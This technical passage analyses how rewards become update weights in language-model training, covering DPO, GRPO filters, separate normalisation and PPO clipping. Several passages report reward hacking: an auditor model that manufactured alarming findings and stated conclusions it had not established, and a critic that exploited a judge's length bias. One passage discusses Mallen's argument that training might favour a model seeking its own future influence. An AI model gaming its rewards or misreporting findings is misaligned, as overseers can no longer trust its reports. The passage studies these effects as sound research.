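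The size of the push depends on q, and so on the model's training history. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) points out that every pair starts with a margin of zero, which makes q one half, and that the push weakens continuously as the margin grows. With β = 0.1, the winner starts with a weight of 0.05 and the loser with −0.05. If earlier steps have raised the probability of each of the 280 tokens in y by 5% and left y′ unchanged, the margin is 0.1 × 280 × ln 1.05, or 1.37, and q is 0.80. The weight on y is then only 0.02 if it wins again, and −0.08 if it loses. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this adjustment could make the model's output degenerate.

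The weight stays at −βq while the sample's reward is below its sibling's, and at β(1 − q) while it is above. The jump between these levels is β for any q. If the scores tie, the trainer usually drops the pair, which gives a weight of zero, between the two levels.

Rejection sampling, best-of-n and DPO are therefore all monotone in own reward, but none is strictly monotone. For DPO, this holds once the pair is fixed. With larger groups, the trainer must also choose which answers to pair, and selection rules that skip the worst answer can break monotonicity. The result applies to update weights rather than probabilities. Under DPO, even the preferred answer can become less likely, as *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports for a small model.

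### A noisy judge turns the step into a slope

Real judges make mistakes, so the better answer does not always win. The reward model that Dong and colleagues trained agreed with the human choice in about 75% of test pairs. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) reports a test in which two of Google's Gemini models judged 2,046 descriptions of how a simulated lunar landing continued. Both models were more accurate when they compared descriptions than when they scored each one separately, but their accuracy was modest either way. The stronger model's scores also bunched together, with 731 of the descriptions getting a 9, so about half of the comparisons a trainer could build from its scores would have been ties.

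Suppose the judge picks the sample with probability p. The sample then gets β(1 − q) with probability p and −βq with probability 1 − p, so its expected update weight is

p·β(1 − q) − (1 − p)·βq = β(p − q)

The terms in pq cancel, leaving the gap between the sample's actual chance of winning, p, and the chance implied by the model, q. Since q is already set when the judge decides, the sample's reward r affects only p. If a higher reward always improves the odds of winning, it always increases expected reinforcement. Under the Bradley–Terry model, p is 1/(1 + e^(−(r − r′))), where r′ is the sibling's reward, and the step becomes an S-shaped curve between the same two levels. The table uses β = 0.1.

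| Lead over the sibling, r − r′ | Perfect judge, q = 0.5 | Noisy judge, q = 0.5 | Noisy judge, q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.050 | −0.038 | −0.068 |
| 0 | 0 (pair dropped) | 0 | −0.030 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.023 | −0.007 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.018 |

With a noisy judge, a sample that leads its sibling by 2 points gets more weight than one that leads by 1, because it wins more often. Going from 2 to 4 adds less, and beyond that the weight barely rises. In the last column, a sample that is one point better than its sibling has a negative weight. The judge would pick it 73% of the time, but the model already implies 80%, so on average training pulls the two answers closer together. Raising the sample's reward still raises its weight, but the lead at which the weight becomes positive depends on how far the pair has already moved.

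Noise has the same effect in the other two schemes. If a grader's errors sometimes lift a 68 above a pass mark of 70, then a 69 passes more often than a 68, and its expected weight is higher. Larger errors widen the range of scores over which this happens. Far above the cutoff, a higher reward adds almost no expected weight, because the sample was already nearly certain to pass.

These are averages over the verdicts the judge might have given. Any single verdict still produces one of the two fixed weights. If a trainer records one verdict for a pair and reuses it, DPO keeps pushing towards that verdict, even if it was mistaken. A trainer can avoid this by collecting several verdicts and using the share of votes. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes an earlier variant, conservative DPO, that works this way. If seven of ten raters prefer the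 sample, its weight is β(0.7 − q), which is the expected weight above, and the push stops once q reaches 0.7.

The method that paper itself proposes also multiplies the margin by 2p − 1, where p is the share of votes, so that pairs with nearly even votes count for little. Its formula for the weight is

β(2p − 1)/(1 + e^((2p − 1)m))

Under this rule, a clearer win doesn't always bring stronger reinforcement. Once the margin exceeds about 1.28, the weight peaks before the vote is unanimous. At a margin of 4, where the model already implies a 98% chance of winning, a sample that 66% of raters prefer gets a weight of 0.070β, and one that 95% prefer gets 0.024β. The weight falls because the larger multiplier also makes the pair look more thoroughly learned.

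Other designers restore the size of the reward gap because they have exact scores. In routing and scheduling problems, for instance, a program can compute how good each solution is. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) calls a yes-or-no label unnecessarily restrictive for such problems and weights each pair by its normalized reward gap. Sun and colleagues instead train the model's margin to match a target that grows with the gap. One version of their rule applies the same S-shaped curve in every update, whereas a noisy judge produces that curve only on average.

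### Comparisons as rewards in 2026

Comparisons are also used in algorithms that need a number for each sample. *ArenaRL* (2026) scores an agent's attempt at an open-ended task by the share of its siblings that it beats. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) uses the same kind of win rate as a baseline for training on long written answers, then applies GRPO's normalization. If we treat the judge's underlying assessment of an answer as its reward, reinforcement rises with reward in steps, one for each sibling beaten. In a group of eight without ties, the win rates are 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. After normalization, each sibling beaten adds 0.44 to the update weight, from −1.53 for the worst answer to 1.53 for the best. With ordinary scores, an answer far ahead of the rest could reach 2.65 under GRPO, but here it can't exceed 1.53. Comparing every pair in a group of eight takes 28 comparisons, and the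 number grows with the square of the group size, so ArenaRL tests tournament formats that need fewer comparisons against the full one.

In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) at Anthropic turned to comparisons after two other rewards failed. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, as an auditor that questions another model to find hidden behaviors. The first reward scored how concerning the auditor's findings were. The second was a pass or fail on target models whose instructions contained a planted behavior. The auditor learned to exploit both, by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it hadn't established.

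Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target, with the same planted behavior, in the same scenario. This reward proved more robust. In the best configuration, the auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, while the larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.0. Its realism score rose from 4.6 to 14.0, compared with 13.1 for Opus, although the training didn't optimize realism separately. This auditor mostly ran controlled experiments, varying its questions to map how the target reasoned, while the auditor trained on the pass/fail reward became aggressive and manipulative.

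The comparison more likely worked because a judge who sees two investigations of the same target side by side can more easily tell which one has evidence behind it than because its reward is flat past the point of winning. That flatness does mean that further exaggeration earns nothing, whereas a score for concerningness rewards a more alarming report up to the top of the scale. But the pass/fail reward was also flat above its cutoff, and the auditor exploited it anyway. The comparison also doesn't explain all of the success, since the best configuration devoted half of each batch to calibration training, and Rosu and Wang found that they needed targets with nothing to hide to keep false alarms low.

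Models can also exploit contests decided by a judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticize the solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes in its favor, and the critic got the remainder. In preliminary experiments without a word limit on critiques, the critic wrote much longer ones and won on almost every prompt, because the judge was biased towards long texts. With a limit, the judge stayed accurate for much longer than when it assessed solutions without a critic. A comparator can be exploited in the same way. It removes the incentive to win by a larger margin, but any trick that wins the comparison still earns the full weight.

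## Group filters and separately normalized rewards: how a higher reward can earn less

A few of the rules above can reduce a sample's reinforcement as its reward rises, but only when scores are far apart or, with preference pairs, once training has separated the two answers. Two common additions to GRPO can do this at ordinary scores. One drops whole groups that are too easy or too hard. The other normalizes several rewards separately and then adds the results.

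### Dropping groups that are too easy or too hard

Groups whose answers are all right or all wrong get zero weight under GRPO, so the computing time spent on them is wasted. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, filters out these groups through *dynamic sampling*. The trainer draws 16 answers to each prompt, discards every prompt whose answers are all correct or all wrong, and keeps drawing until it has a full batch of 512 prompts. Without this step, the number of useful prompts per batch shrinks as the model improves, which makes the gradient noisier.

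A 32-billion-parameter model trained with dynamic sampling scored 50% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 42% when trained with the same recipe without it. This was the largest gain from any single change in the recipe. The researchers added dynamic sampling last, though, so the gain may depend on the other changes.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports less favorable results. Accuracy peaked around step 75, and dynamic sampling held the model back after that. The paper suggests that the filter may remove all the correct answers to a prompt and leave only inferior ones, but the published rule cannot do this because it keeps or drops each group as a whole.

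*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) raises a more plausible concern, that the filter concentrates training on prompts of medium difficulty. If the model solves a prompt 5% of the time, 44% of groups of 16 contain no correct answer, and if it solves the prompt 1% of the time, 85% do. These groups would have had zero weights anyway, but the filter replaces them with prompts the model finds easier. Reinforce-Ada instead draws more answers to the harder prompts.

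For pass/fail rewards, dynamic sampling doesn't change how a sample's weight depends on its own reward, because it drops only groups in which every weight is already zero. Stricter filters do change this. Some trainers keep a group only if, for example, between 25% and 75% of its answers pass. In a group of eight, a lone correct answer then gets a weight of zero instead of 2.65, the same weight it would get if it had failed.

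### Why pass/fail rewards are safe

No such filter can make passing worse than failing. If every reward is 0 or 1, the group mean lies between 0 and 1. A failing sample is therefore never above the mean, so subtracting the mean gives it a weight of zero or less. A passing sample is never below the mean, so its weight is zero or more. Dividing by a positive standard deviation doesn't change these signs, and dropping the group sets the weight to zero. Whatever the siblings scored,

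w(0) ≤ 0 ≤ w(1)

The inequality holds whether the trainer drops the group after a pass, after a fail, after both or after neither.

The same proof covers rules that multiply the weights by a positive number. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), a variant of dynamic sampling, increases the weights of correct answers on hard prompts, and those weights stay positive. Yu and colleagues tested a "hard-focused" rule that multiplies each GRPO weight by 0.5/√p, where p is the share of the group that passes. A passing sample raises p, which shrinks its own multiplier, but the resulting weight is still at least zero.

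With graded scores, the shrinking multiplier can give a higher score a smaller weight. Suppose a trainer applied the hard-focused formula to scores between 0 and 1, with the group mean in place of p, and seven of the eight samples in a group scored 0.5. The eighth would get a weight of 1.85 if it scored 0.6, but only 1.76 if it scored 1. Yu and colleagues define the formula only for pass/fail rewards, so their experiments don't have this problem, but extending the formula to graded scores could introduce it.

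### Filters on graded rewards

The clearest failure comes from filtering groups by their mean reward. Suppose the trainer drops groups with a mean above 0.8 as too easy, and four of the five responses in a group score 0.76.

| Own reward | Group mean | Trainer keeps the group? | GRPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.748 | Yes | −2 |
| 0.90 | 0.788 | Yes | 2 |
| 1.00 | 0.808 | No | 0 |

A score of 0.9 earns the maximum weight for a group of five, and a perfect score earns nothing. Tied siblings make the drop as large as possible, but it doesn't depend on them. Let T be the cutoff and m the siblings' mean. When the sample's reward is just high enough to bring the group mean to T, the sample's lead over the group mean is

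(G − 1)(T − m)

If the siblings' mean is below the cutoff, this lead is positive, so the sample loses a positive weight if its reward rises any further. This happens unless the grader's scale ends before that point.

A lower cutoff fails in the opposite way. Suppose four samples in a group score 0.3, and the trainer drops groups with a mean below 0.25 as too hard. If a fifth sample scores 0, the mean is 0.24, so the trainer drops the group and the sample's weight is zero. If it scores 0.1 instead, the mean is 0.26, so the group stays and the sample gets a weight of −2, which means training discourages the slightly better answer.

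These examples are constructed, and the best-documented recipes avoid the problem they show. *DAPO*, for example, uses graded rewards but filters only on correctness. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. Answers longer than 16,384 tokens lose up to one point, with the full penalty at 20,480. Correct answers therefore score from 0 to 1, and wrong ones from −2 to −1.

Because of that gap, raising an answer's reward never lowers its reinforcement if its siblings' rewards stay fixed. If all the siblings are correct, a wrong answer scores below all of them and gets a negative weight, while a correct answer gets zero because the trainer drops the group. If all the siblings are wrong, a wrong answer gets zero and a correct one gets a positive weight. The filter doesn't affect mixed groups. A higher reward doesn't always increase reinforcement, though. When all 16 answers are correct, a shorter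 one can get a higher reward but no more reinforcement.

A correctness filter is safe with graded rewards as long as every correct answer outscores every wrong one. A heavier length penalty would break that condition. Suppose a correct answer scored 1, a wrong one scored 0, and a very long answer lost 2 points. If 15 of the 16 answers in a group were correct but very long, each would score −1. A short wrong answer as the 16th would score 0 and get the maximum weight of 3.87. A short correct answer would score 1 but get no reinforcement, because all 16 answers would then be correct and the trainer would drop the group.

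Other software filters groups by how much their scores vary. NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL* describes a filter that keeps groups whose rewards have a standard deviation above zero. nano-verl's *Recipe* lets the user filter by accuracy or by a graded score, and drops groups whose values are all the same. When the measure is the reward itself, both filters remove only groups whose weights would have been zero.

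AgentScope's *trinity.buffer.operators.filters.reward_filter module* lets the user set a threshold for the standard deviation. Even with a high threshold, raising a sample's reward never lowers its weight in GRPO if its siblings' rewards stay fixed. The formula derived earlier shows that the group's variance depends on d², where d is the sample's reward minus its siblings' mean reward. The filter therefore removes a band of rewards centered on that mean. The sample's weight is negative below the band, zero inside it, and positive above it.

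The same AgentScope module has a second filter, which sorts individual answers by their reward. Dropping low-scoring answers individually is riskier than dropping whole groups. If a trainer removes every answer below 0.2, an answer that scores 0.1 gets no weight, while one that scores 0.3 gets a negative weight if the other answers in its group average 0.6.

Two other libraries would let a user reproduce the failures above. OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* documents a filter that keeps only scores within a chosen range. The user's grading function returns one score for computing update weights and another for the filter, and in the guide's example the two are the same. The example range is 0 to 1, so no answer is excluded for scoring too high. A user who gave partial credit and lowered the upper limit to 0.8 could make a better answer lose its update weight, whether the limit applied to single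 answers or to the group's average.

Prime Intellect, which publishes the training library prime-rl, documents a gate that rejects a group when all of its update weights lie within a set range. The gate removes groups with little to learn from, but it can also cause a higher score to receive less reinforcement. Suppose the range is −0.5 to 0.5, the trainer subtracts only the group mean (the library's default), and three siblings score 0, 0 and 0.9. A fourth sample gets a weight of 0.225 if it scores 0.6, zero if it scores 0.8, and 0.525 if it scores 1. At 0.6, the best sibling is 0.525 above the group mean, so the group is kept. At 0.8, the sample raises the mean enough to cut the sibling's lead to 0.475, so every weight lies within the range and the gate rejects the group.

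prime-rl also has an option that does use the mean of graded rewards. It records each task's latest mean group reward and assigns the task to a pool, and the user can set how often the trainer draws from each pool, or stop it from drawing at all. This acts on later sampling. A high score keeps its full weight in the current step, but it may help move the task into a pool that the trainer seldom uses. None of these documents describes a recipe that drops the current group because its mean graded reward is too high, so that failure remains a possible configuration rather than a known practice.

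### Normalizing several rewards separately

Developers often want several things from an answer, such as correctness and brevity. They usually add up the scores and apply GRPO to the totals. Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA argue in *GDPO* that this loses information. With two answers and two pass/fail rewards, totals of 0 and 1 produce weights of −0.71 and 0.71. Totals of 0 and 2 produce the same weights, even though the better answer passed both tests instead of one.

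Their method normalizes each reward over the group and then adds the results, so the weights in the two cases become ±0.71 and ±1.41. It then normalizes these sums over the whole batch to keep the weights from growing with the number of rewards. Without this last step, training occasionally failed to converge.

In the tool-calling experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy over five runs with the method and 30.2% with GRPO. The share of correctly formatted answers, averaged over the same runs, was 80.7% with the method and 76.3% with GRPO. In mathematics, the second reward was for staying within 4,000 tokens. Another 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.8% on AIME problems before training, 29.4% after training with separate normalization, and 23.1% after training with GRPO. Separate normalization also reduced the share of answers over the token limit from 91.5% to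 6.5%. So on these problems, the method shortened answers without the loss of accuracy that GRPO caused. Results for larger models were less uniform, with GRPO slightly ahead on some benchmarks.

*APE* (2026) also uses the method to train a model that improves prompts for image generators. A second model scores each image on several points. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses the method for search agents and combines the normalized rewards in a weighted sum.

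When each reward is normalized separately, an answer with a lower total reward can receive a higher weight. Suppose a group has four answers, each scored on two rewards. Three of them score (0, 2), (0, 0) and (0, 2), and the fourth could score either (1, 0) or (0, 2).

| Own scores | Total | Weight if normalized separately | Weight if the totals are normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.73 | −0.30 |
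| (0, 2) | 2 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

If the sample's rewards are (1, 0), it is the only one with a nonzero first reward, so its normalized score there is √3, or 1.73. On the second reward, two samples have 2 and two, including this one, have 0, so its normalized score is −1. The sum is 0.73. If its rewards are instead (0, 2), all four samples have 0 on the first reward, which contributes nothing. Three of the four have 2 on the second reward, which gives each of them a normalized score of 0.58, so the sample's sum is also 0.58.

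Normalization removes the scale of each reward. If the second reward were worth 200 points instead of 2, the totals would be 1 and 200, but the separately normalized weights would still be 0.73 and 0.58. The weights depend on how rare a success is within the group. The final step over the batch doesn't undo this, because the sums within each group already add up to zero. That step only divides by the batch's standard deviation, which one sample in a large batch barely affects.

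The reward ranges in the tool-calling experiments would allow a more extreme case. Answers earned 0 or 1 for format and anything from −3 to 3 for the correctness of the call. Suppose an answer's three siblings are all badly formatted, and their calls score 3, −3 and 3. If the grader can still score a badly formatted call, a perfect call in the wrong format totals 3 and gets a weight of 0.58, while a completely wrong call in the right format totals −2 and gets a weight of 0.73. Groups with no other well-formatted answer could be common early on, since the smaller model formatted only 4.7% of its answers correctly on the test benchmark before training.

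Whether this breaks monotonicity depends on what counts as the reward. If one of a sample's scores rises while the other stays the same, its normalized value rises and the other's doesn't change, so the sum rises and the sample gets more weight. Moving from (0, 2) to (1, 0) trades some of one reward for some of the other, and (0, 2) is the higher reward only if the two are added. A model that chose answers by their total would sometimes pass up the one that training reinforces most. If it instead treated the two scores as separate goals, it would first need a way to trade them off.

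Equal totals can also get different weights, as users can see with pass/fail rewards in marimo's interactive demonstration, *GRPO vs GDPO Advantage Comparison*. However, one example in *GDPO* doesn't work. According to the paper, three answers with the scores (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) should get nonzero weights. The second reward is always 1 minus the first, so when the two count equally, their normalized values cancel and all the weights are zero.

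Changing the rewards themselves can remove the conflict. Liu and colleagues found that models tended to maximize the easier reward first, in their case the length reward, and that reducing its weight from 1 to 0.5 made little difference. They then gave the length reward only to correct answers. With this condition, a seven-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

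The condition also restores the rule that a higher total always brings a higher weight. The only possible scores are now (0, 0) for a wrong answer, (1, 0) for a correct answer that is too long, and (1, 1) for a correct answer that is short enough, so each step up raises one score without lowering the other. When the researchers added a third reward for code that runs without errors, some trade-offs became possible again, because a program can run without errors and still fail its tests.

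### Preference pairs that spare the worst answer

When trainers pick a DPO pair from a larger group, they commonly pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. An answer then gets a negative weight if it scores lowest, zero if it falls in the middle, and a positive weight if it scores highest, so raising an answer's own reward never lowers its weight.

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that with this choice, performance fluctuated or declined when they raised the number of answers per prompt from 5 to 200. To look for better pairs among the 200 answers, they picked out seven for each prompt: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. They trained four models on each of the 21 possible kinds of pair, for 84 runs in all.

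In most cases, the best pair was one answer two standard deviations above the mean and another two standard deviations below it. With this pair, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-corrected win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark, about three points higher than with the usual pair. The usual pair produced the lowest training loss, so the researchers suspected overfitting.

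Under this selection rule, a sample can earn less by scoring higher, at both ends of the range. Suppose the scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and β is 0.1. An answer that scores −3 is too far below the target to enter the pair, so its weight is zero. If it had scored −2, it would have been the closest to the target and become the rejected answer, with a weight of −0.05 at the start of training. An answer that scores 2 gets a weight of 0.05, while one that scores 3 gets zero. The scores are invented, but researchers have trained with this selection rule.

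The method that Xiao and colleagues recommend for practical use doesn't have this problem. It chooses the highest-scoring of all the answers and rejects the lowest-scoring of five drawn at random. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for the point two standard deviations below the mean, although for normally distributed scores it averages only 1.16 below. The worst of 200 answers usually isn't rejected, because it has only a 2.5% chance of being among the five. But the draw doesn't depend on the scores. Once the five are drawn, a higher score can move an answer out of last place among them or into first place overall, but never the reverse.

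### Discarding scores that look too good

A trainer might also deliberately make a high reward count for less. A reward model makes mistakes, and an unusually high score may mean an answer has exploited one. If the trainer discards answers that score above a cutoff, reinforcement rises with reward up to that cutoff and then drops to zero.

OpenDCAI's *RMFilter* (2025), a tool for cleaning datasets, scores each instruction and response with a reward model and by default keeps only those between 0.2 and 0.8. A trainer who used it to select a model's own answers for fine-tuning would reinforce an answer that scored 0.7 but discard one that scored 0.9. However, the documentation describes the tool's purpose as removing undesirable or low-quality responses and doesn't mention suspicion of high scores. It also doesn't mention using the tool in a reinforcement learning run.

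OpenRLHF caps extreme scores instead of discarding them. By default, it replaces any raw reward above 10 with 10 and any below −10 with −10, so a response that scores 25 gets as much reinforcement as one that scores 10.

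## From update weight to probability: clipping and interference between samples

The rules so far turn a reward into an update weight. A larger weight usually makes a sample more likely after the training step, but not always. Trainers limit how far a step can go. All samples also change the same parameters, so one sample's update can cancel another's.

### PPO's clipped objective

Generating answers takes time, so a trainer often takes several gradient steps on one batch. Lambert gives one to four as common practice. After the first step, the model differs from the one that wrote the answers. PPO measures the difference for each token with a ratio:

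ρ = π(token)/π_old(token)

Here π_old is the model that generated the batch, and both probabilities take the prompt and the earlier tokens as given. For each token, the trainer then tries to increase

min(ρ·w, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·w)

The clip function replaces ρ with 1 + ε if ρ is above 1 + ε, and with 1 − ε if ρ is below 1 − ε. The constant ε is often 0.2. GRPO normally uses the same objective with its own update weights.

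When w is positive, making the token more likely increases the objective until ρ reaches 1 + ε. Above that, the minimum is the clipped term, which is constant, so the gradient is zero. When w is negative, the gradient is zero once ρ falls below 1 − ε, but if ρ is above 1 + ε, the gradient remains and pushes the probability back down. *KLip-PPO* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a token's gradient vanishes only where a further change would move the ratio farther outside the range.

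The gradient of ρ equals ρ times the gradient of the log probability, so where clipping does not act, the token's effective weight is ρw. With ε = 0.2:

| Ratio so far | Effective weight if w = −1 | If w = 1 | If w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.3 | −1.3 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the effective weight rises or stays the same from left to right. Within one gradient step, clipping can prevent a larger update weight from strengthening reinforcement, but it cannot make a larger weight cause weaker reinforcement.

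Clipping caps the effect of a positive weight at 1 + ε times its size but sets no such limit for a negative one, so at a ratio of 5, a weight of −1 acts like −5. *Rewards as Labels* (2026) warns that a few wrong answers whose tokens have become much more likely since sampling can dominate the gradient of a whole group.

Clipping also limits rare tokens more than common ones in absolute terms. *BandPO* (2026) points out that under a fixed range for the ratio, the allowed change in a token's probability is proportional to its old probability. With ε = 0.2, a token at 1% reaches the upper limit at 1.2%, and one at 50% reaches it at 60%. Two tokens with the same positive weight may therefore gain very different amounts of probability. Lambert notes that this can prevent a model from learning rare but important tokens, such as key reasoning steps. DAPO raises the upper limit so that such tokens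 can gain more probability, while *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) keeps a bounded gradient for tokens past the limit.

### Does clipping limit the value of a high return?

In a January 2026 Redwood Research post, Mallen argues that beyond some point a higher return brings no more selection. Mallen assumes that clipping stops an action's probability from changing by more than about 20% in one training step. Training would then favor a model that aimed directly at its own future influence over one that chased extreme returns. Mallen also considers it quite plausible that the model would keep valuing return, but through a bounded function such as an S-shaped curve or a straight line cut off at a maximum.

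Clipping does nothing on the first gradient step, because the model has not changed yet and every ratio is 1. Each token gets its full update weight, however large. In the arithmetic example from the first section, one step raised the probability of D from 25% to 31.3%, a ratio of 1.25, and a clipping limit of 1.2 would not have prevented this. If the trainer takes only one step per batch, clipping never acts unless the software that generates answers uses an older version of the model than the one being trained.

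The limit also applies to each token separately, so if each of 100 tokens became 20% more likely, the probability of the whole answer would rise by a factor of about 80 million without any token passing the limit. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which Lambert describes as an extension of GRPO, uses one ratio for the whole answer. But that ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so limiting it does not keep the change in the answer's total probability within 20% either.

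Even for single tokens, the limit is not strict. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) reports PPO ratios above 4 on almost all of its benchmark tasks, which were outside language modeling, despite a limit of 1.2. A token's own gradient is zero past the limit, but gradients from other samples can push its probability further out. Across a million samples, the condition for this held in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) reports ratios between about 0.007 and 4.48 on a simulated walking robot with ε = 0.1. The ratios kept growing as the trainer took more passes over each batch. Language model training usually takes fewer passes, so its ratios may stray less.

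In the footnote, Mallen also calls the mechanism "advantage clipping", which suggests a limit on the update weight itself. If a trainer replaced every weight above 2 with 2, reinforcement would level off at a weight of 2 on every step. PPO instead limits the ratio, so the cutoff depends on how far the token's probability has already moved. To illustrate the difference, suppose each step raises a rare token's log probability by 0.05ρw, nothing else affects the token, and the trainer takes four steps with ε = 0.2.

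| Update weight | Steps before clipping stops the push | Final ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | All 4 | 1.11 |
| 1 | All 4 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.38 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.22 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.49 |

Over several steps, a larger weight can leave the token slightly less likely than a smaller one would, because the larger step passes the limit sooner. With a weight of 3, the ratio after one step is 1.16, which is still below the limit, so the trainer takes another large step. A weight of 4 brings the ratio to 1.22, which is above the limit, and the trainer stops raising the token's probability. The curve also has no ceiling, since a large enough weight overshoots the limit on the first step.

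Clipping therefore gives only weak support to the idea that training favors a bounded function of return. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) leaves clipping out of its analysis of GRPO, arguing that the model barely changes between sampling and training and citing earlier work in which removing clipping did not hurt performance. Normalization gives stronger support, because it prevents GRPO from assigning a weight above 2.65 in a group of eight, whatever the grader's score, and this limit applies from the first step.

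Mallen's point that clipping acts on each action separately holds up better. Raising a shared reward can therefore reinforce some actions more strongly without affecting others. One token in an answer may have reached its limit while the next has not, in which case a higher reward strengthens reinforcement only for the second. Mallen suggests that this could favor a model that cares about the return on each action over one that cares about the reward for the whole episode.

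### Clipping the length of the gradient

As a separate safeguard, trainers often shorten the whole batch's gradient if it is too long. In the arithmetic experiment, Soubki and colleagues took one step per batch without PPO's clipping, but they limited the gradient's length to 1.

To see whether this can make a larger weight counterproductive, let g be the batch's gradient, gᵢ the gradient of one sample's log probability, and c the maximum length. If g is longer than c, the trainer multiplies it by c/|g|. For a small step, the sample's log probability then changes by about

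ηc(gᵢ·g)/|g|

where gᵢ·g is the inner product of the two gradients. The product is positive when they point in broadly the same direction and negative when they point in broadly opposite ones. Now raise the sample's own weight slightly and leave the other weights alone. This adds a little more of gᵢ to g, and the change in log probability responds in proportion to

(|gᵢ|²|g|² − (gᵢ·g)²)/|g|³

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (gᵢ·g)² is never larger than |gᵢ|²|g|², so the expression is never negative. To first order, limiting the gradient's length can therefore weaken the effect of a larger weight but cannot reverse it. The sample's log probability can't rise by more than about ηc|gᵢ|, so the benefit of a larger weight levels off, as it does under GRPO's normalization.

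### Interference between samples

The last result kept the siblings' weights fixed. When the trainer subtracts the group's mean, however, a higher reward for one sample lowers the weights of its siblings. If a sibling resembles the sample, lowering the sibling's probability may also lower the sample's.

Let Kᵢⱼ be the inner product of the log-probability gradients of samples i and j. For a small step on one group, sample i's log probability changes by about

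(η/G) Σⱼ wⱼKᵢⱼ

The sum includes the sample itself, whose own term is wᵢKᵢᵢ. Kᵢᵢ is the squared length of its gradient, so it is never negative. Raising the sample's reward by one point raises its own weight by (G − 1)/G and lowers each sibling's weight by 1/G. The change in its log probability therefore increases by

η(G − 1)/G² × (Kᵢᵢ − the average of Kᵢⱼ over its siblings)

A higher reward makes the sample more likely only if Kᵢᵢ exceeds that average. Samples for other prompts also affect its probability, but under the mean-only rule their weights do not depend on this reward, so they do not affect the comparison. The formula assumes plain gradient steps, so the numbers would differ somewhat with optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter separately.

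In a group of two, suppose K₁₁ = 1, K₁₂ = 1.5 and K₂₂ = 4. The second gradient is then twice as long as the first and points about 41 degrees away from it. If the first sample scores 1 and the second scores 0, their weights are 0.5 and −0.5, and the log probabilities change by

- first sample: (η/2)(0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1.5) = −0.125η
- second sample: (η/2)(0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 4) = −0.625η

Both answers become less likely, including the better one, and the probability they lose goes to other answers. The step still favors the first answer relative to the second. Raising the first sample's reward to 3 makes its log probability fall further, by 0.375η. If the original rewards were swapped, so that the first sample scored 0 and the second scored 1, the first sample's log probability would rise by 0.125η.

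This reversal can happen only if at least one sibling has a longer gradient than the sample, because K₁ⱼ can't exceed the product of the two gradients' lengths. Unlikely answers tend to have longer gradients, so the risk is greatest when a high-probability correct answer has a similar but low-probability wrong sibling.

A lookup table never has this problem when its answers are distinct. Such a model stores a separate number for each answer to each prompt and turns the numbers into probabilities, like the four-letter model in the first section. If p₁ and pⱼ are the current probabilities of the sample and a sibling,

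K₁₁ − K₁ⱼ = 1 − p₁ + pⱼ

This is always positive, so a higher reward always makes the sample more likely. If a higher reward fails to do so in a real model, the cause is that different answers share parameters.

Even in a lookup table, equal update weights don't produce equal gains in probability. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) trained a small artificial model with three correct answers. GRPO gave all correct samples in a group the same weight, but the model drew the more likely answers more often, so their probabilities rose more. One correct answer came to dominate even when all three started equally likely, because chance differences in sampling grew over time. The total probability of a correct answer stayed high throughout.

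In language models, the products Kᵢⱼ partly reflect how the model solved a problem. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, compared correct answers that a seven-billion-parameter model gave to mathematics problems. Pairs that used the same method had much higher products than pairs that used different methods, whose products were weakly positive or negative. So reinforcing one algebraic solution tends to strengthen the others. If the pattern extends to wrong answers, a failed attempt at the same problem is most likely to interfere with a correct answer's reinforcement when both use the same method.

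### Correct answers that become less likely

Researchers first studied this problem closely in DPO, where they call it likelihood displacement. DPO pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down with equal weight, so, as in a group of two, the chosen answer becomes more likely only if K₁₁ exceeds K₁₂. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) used the inner product K₁₂ to explain why the two probabilities tend to rise or fall together, and named the effect gradient entanglement.

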